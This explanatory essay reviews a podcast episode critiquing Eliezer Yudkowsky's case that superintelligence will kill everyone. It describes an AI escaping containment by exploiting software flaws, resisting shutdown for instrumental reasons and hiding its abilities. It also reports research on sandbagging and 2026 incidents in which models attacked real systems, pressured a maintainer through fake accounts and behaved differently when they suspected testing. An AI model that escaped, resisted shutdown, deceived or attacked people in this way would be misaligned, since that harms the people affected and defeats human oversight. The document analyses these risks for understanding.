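# Decoding the Gurus on Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for AI doom

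## What is the episode, and what was it answering?

*Decoding the Gurus* is a podcast in which two academics, Chris Kavanagh and Matthew Browne, play clips of well-known public figures and comment on their arguments and rhetoric. On 10 June 2023 they released an episode about Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task), it will probably kill everyone. The episode is titled "Eliezer Yudkowksy: AI is going to kill us all" (the misspelling is the show's) and runs for 3 hours, 21 minutes and 4 seconds, according to *Explore every episode of Decoding the Gurus* in the My Podcast Data catalogue. It is based on a long interview that Yudkowsky gave to the podcaster Lex Fridman that spring.

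The episode asks whether Yudkowsky behaves like a guru and whether his argument about AI is sound. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because someone can have every mannerism of a guru and still be right about AI.

### The hosts and their method

Kavanagh, a Northern Irish anthropologist who lives in Japan, is an associate professor of psychology at Rikkyo University and holds a research post at Oxford. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he was a guest, he mainly studies the psychological and social effects of religious belief and collective ritual. Browne is a professor of psychology at CQUniversity in Queensland, Australia, where he studies gambling and the psychology of anti-vaccine attitudes. Both men have long been interested in conspiracy theories, according to the notes for their guest appearance in *Drs. Matt Browne & Chris Kavanagh*.

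The podcast grew out of the pandemic. Browne told the news service at his university, CQUniversity, that he and Kavanagh had watched conspiracy theories multiply in 2020 and noticed self-appointed "gurus" driving many of them. He said gurus used to be mostly religious or spiritual, while newer ones appeal to a cultural, political or conspiratorial outlook. The hosts call such people secular gurus, meaning public figures who win a following by offering special insight, usually outside a religious setting.

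Their first episode, in September 2020, covered Eric and Bret Weinstein, brothers who claim that a "Distributed Idea Suppression Complex" keeps important science from the public. Jordan Peterson has been a regular subject since. But the hosts have also decoded the historian Rutger Bregman, the video essayist Natalie Wynn and, two months after Yudkowsky, Noam Chomsky. So an episode about someone isn't in itself a verdict on them. The show's blurb, which appears in full in My Podcast Data's *Discover detailed insights for Decoding the Gurus*, includes the question "Are they revolutionary thinkers or just grifters with delusions of grandeur?"

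For a decoding, the hosts pick one interview, several interviews (four for Chomsky), or part of a longer recording, such as 20 minutes of a question-and-answer session with the health podcaster Andrew Huberman. They play excerpts and pause to discuss them. They ask whether the reasons support the claims, and look for rhetorical moves and ways the speaker builds up his own standing. Separately, and mostly for paying subscribers, they score the person on the Gurometer, their rubric for guru-like traits. Some subjects respond, as the writer and podcaster Sam Harris did when he came on the show in February 2024 to dispute what the hosts had said about him.

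A decoding therefore tests how someone argues in the chosen material, which may be a small part of what they have written or said. The hosts admit this, joking in their description of the Chomsky episode that they "blatantly ignore most of his output". The limit matters more for Yudkowsky than for most guests, because his case is spread across two decades of essays and the hosts were working from a chat.

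### The interview

The interview is no. 368 in Fridman's series. Its full title on the host's site, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, is "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization". According to the published outline, the two men first spend about 39 minutes on GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had just released, and on whether anyone should make such a model freely available. They then discuss what "AGI" means (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Next come 43 minutes on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and 52 minutes on "How AGI may kill us", the longest segment. Shorter segments cover evolution, consciousness, aliens, timelines and Yudkowsky's ego, and the last two topics are mortality and love.

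The episode's final segment begins at 3 hours and 18 minutes, so the episode is about as long as the interview it discusses. Since the hosts also talk a great deal, they can have played only part of the interview. Fridman's page links to Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which is the fuller written version of the argument.

Kavanagh and Browne had already decoded Fridman, the interviewer, in a July 2022 episode that also covered one of his guests, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Their description of the Yudkowsky episode makes fun of both Fridman and Yudkowsky. It opens with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a human trapped among slow-thinking aliens, which somewhat confused Fridman, who preaches universal love.

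### How Yudkowsky got there

Yudkowsky is self-taught, and he at first wanted to build the smarter-than-human AI he now warns against. On 27 July 2000, when he was 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official purpose in those years, from its tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

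The hurry made sense if, as Yudkowsky then assumed, a very smart machine would automatically be nice. He told Sam Harris in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025) that people had become a bit smarter, more powerful and nicer over history, and that he had thought these changes were firmly tied together. He said he first had a slight doubt in 2001, and by about 2003 he saw the danger as a big deal.

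A much earlier account, Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), dates the break to late 2002. Looking back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997, he realized that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. The particular mistake shook him less than the discovery that good intentions and clever arguments had not protected him, or as he put it, "that Nature was allowed to kill me". He concluded that his younger self could have been saved only by refusing to go ahead until he knew it was safe, and he now asks much the same of the whole AI industry.

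Readers were already complaining about his manner. One of the first commenters on that 2008 essay asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and found it odd that someone so willing to admit mistakes wrote as though he had never made any. Fifteen years later, the hosts of a podcast about gurus were obviously interested in the same question.

Over the next two decades Yudkowsky and his institute worked on alignment, which hardly anyone else was studying when they started. He also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, and both LessWrong, a site he co-founded, and the rationalist community grew up around them. The hosts also mention his very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The technical work did not go as he had hoped. In the conversation with Harris, he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, said that alignment was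 moving too slowly and AI too fast, and that all they could usefully do now was warn people. The institute shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication in 2023.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky had been asking people to worry about a machine nobody had seen. Once anyone with a browser could talk to a program that wrote essays and computer code, he needed less explanation to suggest that its successors might outthink people. Soares told Harris that after ChatGPT many more people wanted to discuss the danger, including policymakers. He had brought many arguments to those meetings, but found that people outside Silicon Valley often accepted the simple version immediately.

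Yudkowsky went on one podcast after another. In February he appeared on Bankless, a show about cryptocurrency. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, the host had to explain to listeners who he was, and joked that he was working to make sure AI "doesn't come kill us all", or at least doesn't ban crypto. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Lunar Society podcast, spent four hours suggesting reasons why AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky told him why each was wrong. The LessWrong post *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* described that interview as part of "a real media blitz tour". The tour also included an article in Time magazine, a TED talk and the Fridman interview. Time later put him on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to the notes for Sam Harris's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025).

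Yudkowsky was also no longer alone in warning that AI could cause human extinction. At the end of May, less than two weeks before the episode came out, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it. Kavanagh and Browne wrote in the episode's description that "now is very much Yudkowsky's moment".

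### The case for doom

Yudkowsky uses "alignment" more narrowly than many people do. He calls an AI aligned if it steers towards what its makers wanted, whatever that was. In the example he gave Harris, a chatbot that talks people into suicide against its makers' wishes is a failure of alignment, but if its makers built it to do that, it is a success of alignment and a failure of niceness. He thinks nobody currently knows how to point a superintelligence at any target, and this worries him more than the prospect of bad people pointing one at a bad target.

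The argument comes up in pieces during a three-hour interview. It is easier to follow in Yudkowsky's talks and in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for newcomers that he co-wrote two years later. In simplified form, it has five premises.

1. AI can far exceed human ability. Human intelligence isn't a ceiling, and once computers can do a task at all they usually go on to do it far better than people. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where in about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

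2. High intelligence does not bring human-friendly goals. Being good at reaching goals is one thing and having good goals is another, just as a chess program will pursue whatever its programmer defines as a win. A superintelligence could understand human values perfectly well and not care about them.

3. Present training does not let makers choose an AI's goals. Engineers don't write the goals in: an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts a vast set of numbers until the system's output scores well, which Yudkowsky compares to growing an organism. Good behaviour in training shows that the AI can produce the output its makers want, but it may be pursuing something that only coincides with their wishes under training conditions.

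4. An AI with other goals has reason to remove humans. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI keeps running and controls more resources, and humans could switch it off, build a rival or simply be in the way. It need not hate anyone, since people could die as a side effect of its remaking the world for its own ends.

5. The first serious failure cannot be corrected. Scientists normally learn by getting things wrong and trying again, but if a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody is left to try again. Practice on weaker systems helps only so far, because those systems cannot yet do what the makers are worried about.

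The fourth premise assumes that a superintelligence will have goals and will keep working towards them when it meets obstacles, which Bensinger and colleagues treat as a separate step. A system that answered questions and wanted nothing would not obviously care about being switched off. Soares replies in the Harris interview that an AI needs no survival instinct to resist. "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," he says, so an AI with a job to do has a reason to stay switched on.

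The fifth premise makes a difficult problem deadly. Without it, an engineer could accept all the other premises and still expect to succeed eventually by building a dangerous system, watching it go wrong and fixing the next version. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he grants that people could probably solve alignment with unlimited time and retries. He expects them to get neither, which is why he wants AI developers to stop.

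He doesn't claim to know how the killing would happen. In the same talk he compares it to playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He can't predict its moves, because if he could he would be just as good at chess, but he can predict that it will win. He told Harris that the route to today's AI had surprised him, because he had expected machines to master mathematics and science before they could hold a conversation or write a passable school essay, but he still thinks he can predict where the route ends.

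Yudkowsky restated the case with Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. The two and their colleague Sabien called it an instant bestseller in an anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username).

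## What do the hosts criticise in the argument, and what do they concede?

In their episode description, which My Podcast Data carries in full, Kavanagh and Browne single out four things from the Fridman interview: the human trapped among slow aliens, the idea that an AI may already be smarter than us and hiding it, the claim that humanity gets only one chance, and the bombing of data centres. The hosts' points below come from that description and from listeners' accounts. Every other objection comes from the person named with it.

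The description is mostly jokes and questions, but the hosts make a real complaint when they wonder whether some people are "taking our sci-fi tropes a little too seriously". Yudkowsky also rejects the film version. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he expects something smarter than us, and indifferent to us, to work out how to kill people quickly and reliably. He doesn't expect the robot armies with glowing red eyes that would make a fun movie.

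A better version of the complaint is that Yudkowsky argues by telling stories, which can be convincing without being evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that his case rests on parables and analogies. They also complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They have a stake in the answer, since they wrote for the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

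### The human in the box

Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine what he would do as a human inside a box connected to an alien civilisation's internet. The human is made of code, can copy himself and is immortal. The aliens think a thousand times more slowly than he does, so waiting a minute for one to answer a question would feel like nearly 17 hours to him. He also dislikes how they run their world, because they have facilities where they bop little aliens on the head.

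In the thought experiment, Fridman first has to escape the aliens' computer. He could try to persuade an alien to help, but because he thinks so much faster than they do, he would do better to find a flaw in their software and copy himself onto their other computers. He can then start changing their world, beginning with the head-bopping facilities. Most of this could be over before the aliens realised anything was happening. Yudkowsky wanted Fridman to see the conflict from the faster side's point of view first, and then to notice that humans building a superintelligence are in the aliens' position.

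The hosts of *Decoding the Gurus* call Yudkowsky's thought experiment elaborate and "not-so-subtle", and say the answer they think he wanted is that you kill them all. Fridman never quite reached that answer. In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, one listener called the exchange "pretty painful" and another remembered seeing Fridman with his head in his hands.

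The setup comes from "That Alien Message", a story Yudkowsky published in 2008. In it, a human race much cleverer than ours sees stars brighten and dim in a pattern, and works out that somebody outside the universe is sending a message. The humans are living in a simulation on the senders' computer, and the senders are so slow that the next instalment takes years to arrive. Meanwhile, the humans deduce the physics of the outside world from a tiny amount of data. Eventually they get access to the senders' internet and acquire tools in the outside world without the senders suspecting. Yudkowsky wrote the story mainly to argue that a very intelligent mind could learn far more from little evidence than people assume. With Fridman, he used the same setup to make a point about conflict.

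It works well as an illustration of ability because anyone can picture having a thousand times longer to think, even if most people find it hard to imagine a mind much smarter than the smartest person they know.

The story is much weaker on motive. The human in the box acts because he feels sorry for the little aliens, but Yudkowsky expects an AI to lack compassion. To apply the story to an AI, a listener also needs the fourth premise of his case, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion complained that the interview never explained this properly to a new audience. Without that explanation, people tend to assume that a machine would have to make some strange leap before it turned on them. That probably explains some of the hosts' mockery too, because "you kill them all" sounds unhinged if nobody has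 said why.

Another commenter, new to the site, thought the story "smuggles in an assumption of alienness". Because today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the commenter suggested imagining a fast human in a box in a *human* world instead. The commenter put the mathematician John von Neumann in the box, sped up and copied hundreds of times, and doubted that he would kill everyone even if he strongly disapproved of factory farming. Fridman had raised a similar point in the interview. Yudkowsky answered that the text is only a "shadow" of what people are like inside, and that a system trained to predict the text would learn a great deal about humans without necessarily being one.

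The commenter also argued mathematically that different methods of searching for a function's highest point tend to find the same point, so it shouldn't matter much that evolution produced human minds and gradient descent produces artificial ones. Someone replied that these methods generally find only a *nearby* peak, and which one they find depends on where they start, so two very different minds could be about equally good at predicting human text. The reply is correct about the mathematics, but it shows only that training could produce an alien mind, and the commenter was asking how likely that is. Another reply, closer to Yudkowsky's own view, was that humans are a small part of the range of possible minds, and nobody knows how to steer training reliably towards the part they want.

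Another newcomer to the site asked why an immortal mind would be impatient at all. In the story he has two good reasons, because the facilities keep running while he waits and the aliens might switch off the box. But both apply only if he already wants something badly, so they depend on the missing argument about goals.

### Could an AI already be hiding its ability?

The hosts joke that AI may already be smarter than us and "lulling us into a false sense of security", and that Chris may be part of ChatGPT's plot to manipulate Matt. The joke raises a fair objection that both a brilliant chatbot and a stupid one would fit the theory, since a machine hiding its intelligence would act stupid.

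Yudkowsky's comments on GPT-4 were milder. When Fridman asked whether he would recognise a general intelligence, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was "kind of on the threshold", maybe just barely general. He admitted that he had expected some final discovery to produce something clearly general. Instead, OpenAI had probably taken much the same design as GPT-3 and used about 20 times as much computing power.

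Yudkowsky worried that an AI's good behaviour might conceal what it is really like. He compared a language model to an alien actress, who might play a human perfectly without being anything like one. He also told Fridman about a user of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose child had symptoms of poisoning from green potatoes. The user said that they couldn't afford an ambulance and that if the child died, it would be God's will. The chatbot's main reply was that it could no longer discuss the subject, but the suggested replies underneath were appeals to the parent not to give up, because doctors can treat the poisoning if they catch it early. The transcript alone doesn't show whether something inside was trying to get round a filter or a text predictor was producing the likely next words in a second place on the screen.

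In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, one commenter thought Yudkowsky's position couldn't be falsified in his lifetime, and that it had brought him influence a mainstream view would not have. Another took his position as a sign of sincerity, because nobody will be left to praise him if he is right.

The narrower claim that a particular model is hiding a particular skill is easier to test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without it. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the skill. So if a model still scores low after such training, that is some evidence that it can't do the task. The evidence is weaker if the model actively resists the test, and may be very weak if the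 model is smarter than the testers.

By 2026 researchers also had real incidents to examine. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examined a security test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays, the model was no less likely to attack when told that its target was a real, uninvolved person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is close to Yudkowsky's fear that a model can give the right answer about ethics and then do the opposite. Newer models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how they would behave if they thought nobody was checking.

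*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) studied four other cases, in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the finding isn't flattering, and the behaviour it describes is more like recklessness than patient scheming. Taken together, the incidents show that models sometimes deceive people to get a task done, but not that any model has pretended to be less capable than it is.

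### Only one chance

In the hosts' version of the third claim, we have one chance to rein in the chatbots, or they will turn the air to acid and make us all into "microscopic paperclips". The paperclips come from an old thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into something worthless. Yudkowsky told Fridman that in his original version nobody asks for paperclips. The makers lose control of the AI's goals, and its goal turns out to be tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips.

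Yudkowsky also compared alignment to early AI research when he spoke to Fridman. In 1955 a group of scientists proposed to make a significant advance on artificial intelligence in one summer. They were wildly optimistic, and the field spent decades trying things, failing and thinking again. Yudkowsky expects alignment to be at least as full of surprises, but thinks people will have to solve it without the chance to fail and try again. In the TED talk he calls this getting the problem right "on the first critical try".

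Yudkowsky uses "critical" to mean the first attempt at which failure would be fatal, and almost by definition that attempt can't be repeated. He doesn't deny that engineers can and do practise on weaker systems. The disagreement is about how much they learn from those earlier attempts. If the critical system is much like the one before it, engineers will have a lot of relevant experience. But if it differs in some important way, for example because it's the first one able to fool them, their methods may fail just when they need them.

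One way to improve the odds would be to get weaker AIs to help with the research. Yudkowsky told Fridman that this wouldn't work, because people would train those AIs to produce answers that earn a thumbs-up, and such answers needn't be true. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied with two examples:

- Suppose the Wright brothers had asked an adviser how wings produce lift, and the adviser had told them about Bernoulli's principle and left out another effect they needed to know about. They would still have been better off. Their experiments would have shown that something was missing, and they could have gone back and asked.
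- If you ask an AI for the cube root of 148,877, the only answer that earns a thumbs-up is 53, because you can easily check it.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself. He believes that humans could solve alignment and that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so humans should be able to check an AI's suggestions. Someone replied that human researchers working together presumably aren't trying to deceive one another, and that a proposal for aligning a superintelligence is much harder to check than a sum. This is the best defence of Yudkowsky's position, but it doesn't rule out all help from AI. Plenty of useful research consists of small results that people can check, so they could use an AI's help without trusting it completely, as the Wright brothers could with their adviser.

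The gradual progress Yudkowsky described to Fridman also counts somewhat against his argument. When abilities arrive in steps, developers see more failures while they can still respond to them. The 2026 incidents were failures of that kind, and investigators could replay one of them and compare newer models with the old one. Nobody has tested whether the newer models' improvement would carry over to a system that could defeat its investigators.

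### Bombing data centres

The hosts ask, "Should we be bombing data centres?" The question comes from an article Yudkowsky wrote for Time in March 2023. A week earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. One Decision's *AI pioneer it will kill us all* highlights the sentence in which he wrote that if somebody built an AI that was too powerful under present conditions, he expected every human being and all biological life on Earth to die shortly afterwards.

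Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. To enforce the ban, he wanted them to be willing to launch airstrikes on forbidden data centres being built in countries outside the agreement, and to fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

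The hosts' question leaves out the treaty. Yudkowsky was asking states to enforce an international agreement, not telling individuals to attack anything. In an addendum he explained that writers such as George Orwell had taught him to admit openly that politics rests on force. That is a reasonable answer to people who were shocked that he mentioned airstrikes at all, since a ban has little effect if nobody will enforce it. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him the next day what the article was for, he said he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt such a plan, but friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry might be more open to it.

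The harder objection is that a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war that kills millions of people. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how sure you are that the data centre would otherwise kill everyone. Yudkowsky is nearly certain, so he thinks it clearly is. Someone who put the danger at 5% could still support a treaty and inspections, but would want to think much harder about the airstrike.

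People have continued to make the accusation since the article appeared. After attacks on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the podcast Doom Debates devoted an emergency episode to whether Yudkowsky and other AI safety advocates were at fault for "calling for violence".

### What the hosts concede

Kavanagh and Browne call Yudkowsky "something of an eccentric character" but say this doesn't make him wrong. They say that some prominent AI engineers make similar claims in less florid terms, and that one has to respect Yudkowsky's nerve.

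The hosts don't name the engineers, but examples were easy to find in June 2023. Hinton had left Google the month before to speak freely about the dangers. He and Bengio had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, as had the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It would be odd to call the worry cranky when the people building the technology have publicly endorsed it.

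The statement supports much less than Yudkowsky believes, though, since someone who thought the risk was 5% could sign it. The experts also disagreed with each other. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought fears of an AI takeover were absurd.

By late 2026 some developers' statements had moved a little towards Yudkowsky's position, and their actions rather less. He wants everyone to stop, and none of these companies had. Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. OpenAI (September 2026),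 in *Research acceleration*, said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### An objection from inside the field

Three months before the episode, Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student working on machine learning, published a long reply to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) begins with the economist Robin Hanson's observation that outsiders seldom bother to learn the language that small groups with surprising beliefs develop, so they attack the general plausibility of the beliefs instead. A remark about sci-fi tropes is an objection of that sort. Pope wanted to address Yudkowsky's specific claims.

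One disagreement was about whether current methods could lead to AGI. According to a reader's summary under the post, Yudkowsky doubted it, though he thought the money going into the field might produce a different approach. This matters for safety because techniques designed for today's systems might be useless on a different kind of machine. Pope was more confident that current methods would scale, and argued that improvements in ability are usually compatible with existing alignment techniques. Progress since then has favoured him on scaling, since developers have got a very long way with successors to the same approach. The 2026 incidents make his claim about alignment look weaker, because the techniques still apply to the new models but don't work reliably.

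Pope also criticised the comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception and love ice cream. He says an AI trained for one thing may likewise end up wanting another. Pope replied that evolution did not train people's values directly. It shaped the brain's learning machinery and rewards, and each person then acquired particular desires over a lifetime. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. Pope thinks training an AI is more like a person learning, and that the practical lesson is to be careful about what you reward. This is a good objection to using evolution to predict how AI will turn out. But it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's basic worry, because developers can still reward the wrong thing by accident, or reward behaviour that only looks right.

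Pope gave a more technical version of the newcomer's complaint about the alien box. He argued that the range of possible minds may be vast, but training doesn't sample from it at random. The data and the learning method make some minds more likely than others, and the data comes from humans.

Yudkowsky replied briefly that the post was rather long, and asked Pope to choose the strongest part so that he could test whether it held up. Pope chose his response to Yudkowsky's remark that current AI does not improve itself. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him and that he had only meant that a model doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope said this reading hadn't occurred to him. Yudkowsky treated the test as settled and did not go on to the argument about evolution.

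## Does Yudkowsky fit the hosts' picture of a guru, and would it matter?

Yudkowsky's brisk treatment of Pope is the kind of behaviour Kavanagh and Browne like to score. On 9 January 2021, in Decoding the Gurus' *Calibrating the Gurometer* (2021), they introduced the Gurometer, a list of ten traits for rating the gurus in later episodes. By October 2024 they were using eleven, according to the notes for Decoding the Gurus' *Gurometer* (2024). The Yudkowsky episode came out between those dates. Six weeks later the hosts released a tutorial, Decoding the Gurus' *The Science and the Art of Gurometry* (2023), but its description doesn't give the number of traits, so it's unclear whether the rubric had ten or eleven in June 2023.

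### The eleven traits

The hosts' early notes define several of the traits at length, and Petrovič (2022), in *Nara's Commentary on the Gurometer*, copied out and annotated much of them. When the hosts scored the writer Naomi Klein in Decoding the Gurus' *Gurometer* (2025), they took the traits in this order:

- Galaxy-brainness: posing as a polymath with insights into many fields, and waving away the real experts.
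- Cultishness: flattering followers, separating insiders from outsiders, and treating critics as unworthy or malicious.
- Anti-establishmentarianism: holding that universities, the media and the expert consensus are nearly always wrong, so that followers depend more on the guru.
- Grievance mongering: encouraging followers to feel cheated, often with stories of how powerful people denied the guru recognition.
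- Self-aggrandizement: having an inflated idea of one's own importance.
- Cassandra complex: presenting oneself as the one who sees a coming disaster and is not heeded.
- Revolutionary theories: claiming a discovery that would overturn a whole discipline.
- Pseudo-profound bullshit: saying things that sound deep, without caring whether they are true.
- Conspiracy mongering: explaining events by secret plots.
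- Excessive profiteering: exploiting a following for money, for instance by selling dubious supplements.
- Moral grandstanding: making a show of one's own virtue.

Moral grandstanding comes last and is probably the later addition.

The hosts spent about 26 minutes scoring Klein, including less than a minute on grievance mongering and four and a half on conspiracy mongering. They ended with overall scores and a quick round of bonus points. Listeners can add their own scores for each guru and see the collected results, according to the notes for Decoding the Gurus' *Lex and Haidt* (2022). The scoring is not a validated psychological test, and the hosts jokingly list it alongside astrology. They said in 2024 that subscribers could hear scoring episodes for all previous gurus, which presumably include Yudkowsky, but there is no known public score for him.

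### How Yudkowsky measures up

Joseph Lemien posted about the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum when he was partway through it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it overlaps with the rationalist community.) He noted that the hosts had raised two red flags: Yudkowsky listed a variety of fields in which he claimed expertise, and he showed behaviour that fits the Cassandra complex.

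The first is a sign of galaxy-brainness, and his record supports it. He has written with great confidence about AI, quantum physics, consciousness and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). For example, he announced that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics "wins outright given the current state of evidence", although physicists still argue about it. The hosts' notes also describe gurus who drop in learned references that add nothing to their argument. This fits him less well, because his essays usually contain an argument that a specialist can follow and criticize.

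Yudkowsky fits the Cassandra complex very well. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he spent two decades "trying and failing" to keep the world from reaching its present position. But the Cassandra of Greek myth was right, though nobody believed her. An engineer who spent years correctly warning that a dam would burst would also score highly on this trait until it did. A high score therefore describes how someone talks about a danger, and judging whether the danger is real still requires examining the evidence for it.

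Yudkowsky also fits the hosts' picture in his self-aggrandizement. Writing about mistakes he made in 1999, he asked how the forerunners of effective altruism could have known then to put probabilities on their forecasts, since "I haven't told them to do that yet!" He may have been half joking, but plenty of people were already putting probabilities on forecasts without his advice.

Yudkowsky's institute also provided an early example of a revolutionary theory in 2001, when it was developing Flare, a programming language for building AI. Its announcement promised that just learning to read Flare would change how people thought about programming, but hardly anyone has heard of the language since. Garfinkel (2022) quotes the announcement as a case of overconfidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

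The evidence on cultishness is mixed. Some admirers treat Yudkowsky as irreplaceable. In the discussion under *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality*, the interviewer defended the gushing tone by saying that a lot of brilliant thinking "is localized in one living mind". But the interviewer was replying to LessWrong readers who had complained about the fawning. Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to take his word for things, as Garfinkel acknowledges, and he argues with critics in public. A few weeks after the episode, he joined a round table with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson (2023) recalls that he and Marcus sometimes sided against Yudkowsky.

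Anti-establishmentarianism only partly fits Yudkowsky. He thinks the AI industry is reckless, and he is quick to overrule specialists in other fields. But by June 2023 two of the most cited AI researchers in the world were also warning about extinction, so he wasn't relying on his followers to believe that every expert was wrong.

The remaining traits mostly don't suit him. He doesn't need a conspiracy, because the companies he fears announce what they are building. In the TED talk he complained that some of their leaders had joked about killing everyone, which isn't a grievance about his own career. He works for a non-profit institute and put his essays online for free. As for pseudo-profound bullshit, a couple of his early forecasts were specific enough for critics to show that they were wrong. Moral grandstanding is harder to judge. In 2022 he wrote that the most humanity could now hope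 for was to "die with dignity". That is grand language, but it would be hard for anyone who sincerely expects the end of the world to write about it modestly.

Kavanagh gave a fuller account of secular gurus in Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026). He said individual traits can be harmless but the combination is toxic. In his view, a responsible polymath says how confident they are and doesn't offer a system for understanding everything. He becomes suspicious when someone connects speculative ideas about, say, physics or AI with politics, finance and history. He also warned that success in one field leads people to trust someone in others, as happened with Luc Montagnier, a French virologist who did important work and later promoted homeopathy.

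By that standard, Yudkowsky states his views too confidently, and his essays, which run from physics to ethics, come fairly close to a system. He lacks the conspiracy theories and profiteering that make up much of the hosts' picture of a guru. That doesn't quite rule him out, since Kavanagh says some of the gurus he has covered hardly bother with conspiracies either. The evidence supports calling Yudkowsky partly a guru, but not much more.

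### Problems with the rubric

Nara Petrovič, who spent years in a cult, criticised the hosts' notes almost line by line. The commentary is blunt and often sarcastic, and Petrovič asks that it not be taken too seriously, but several of the complaints are good.

The hosts write that gurus show these traits at a "heightened level" compared with ordinary pundits. Petrovič asked where that level starts and requested an example of a genuine guru alongside an example of a fraud. Without such examples, nobody can say what a normal score is, and a confident professor with devoted students and a grudge against journal editors might score quite high.

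Petrovič also thought the description of cultishness fitted the Catholic Church. Even the complaint that gurus accept criticism only from people they consider worthy could apply to scientists who listen only to other scientists. When the hosts write that gurus "strategically" use ambiguity, they assume a motive, but people often back away from a claim because someone has shown them a problem with it.

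Petrovič was working from an older version, and the hosts have since addressed some related questions. Before scoring Klein, they answered listeners' complaints and discussed whether they applied the same standards to everyone and how to judge arguments separately from their conclusions. They had to separate the two when they covered Gary Stevenson, a former trader who campaigns against inequality. In the episode notes, they call his core message important but object to the "guru-tastic packaging".

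In 2026 Kavanagh and Browne also decoded Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in an episode subtitled "AI Will Fix Everything (Probably)". If a man who thinks AI will kill everyone and a man who thinks it will fix everything can both fit the same rubric, we can't use it to judge which of them is right.

### Taking his word for it

Yudkowsky's manner doesn't affect whether his premises are true, but most people who hear him on a podcast can't assess claims about gradient descent. They have to decide how much to believe him, so it is reasonable to ask whether he tends to be overconfident.

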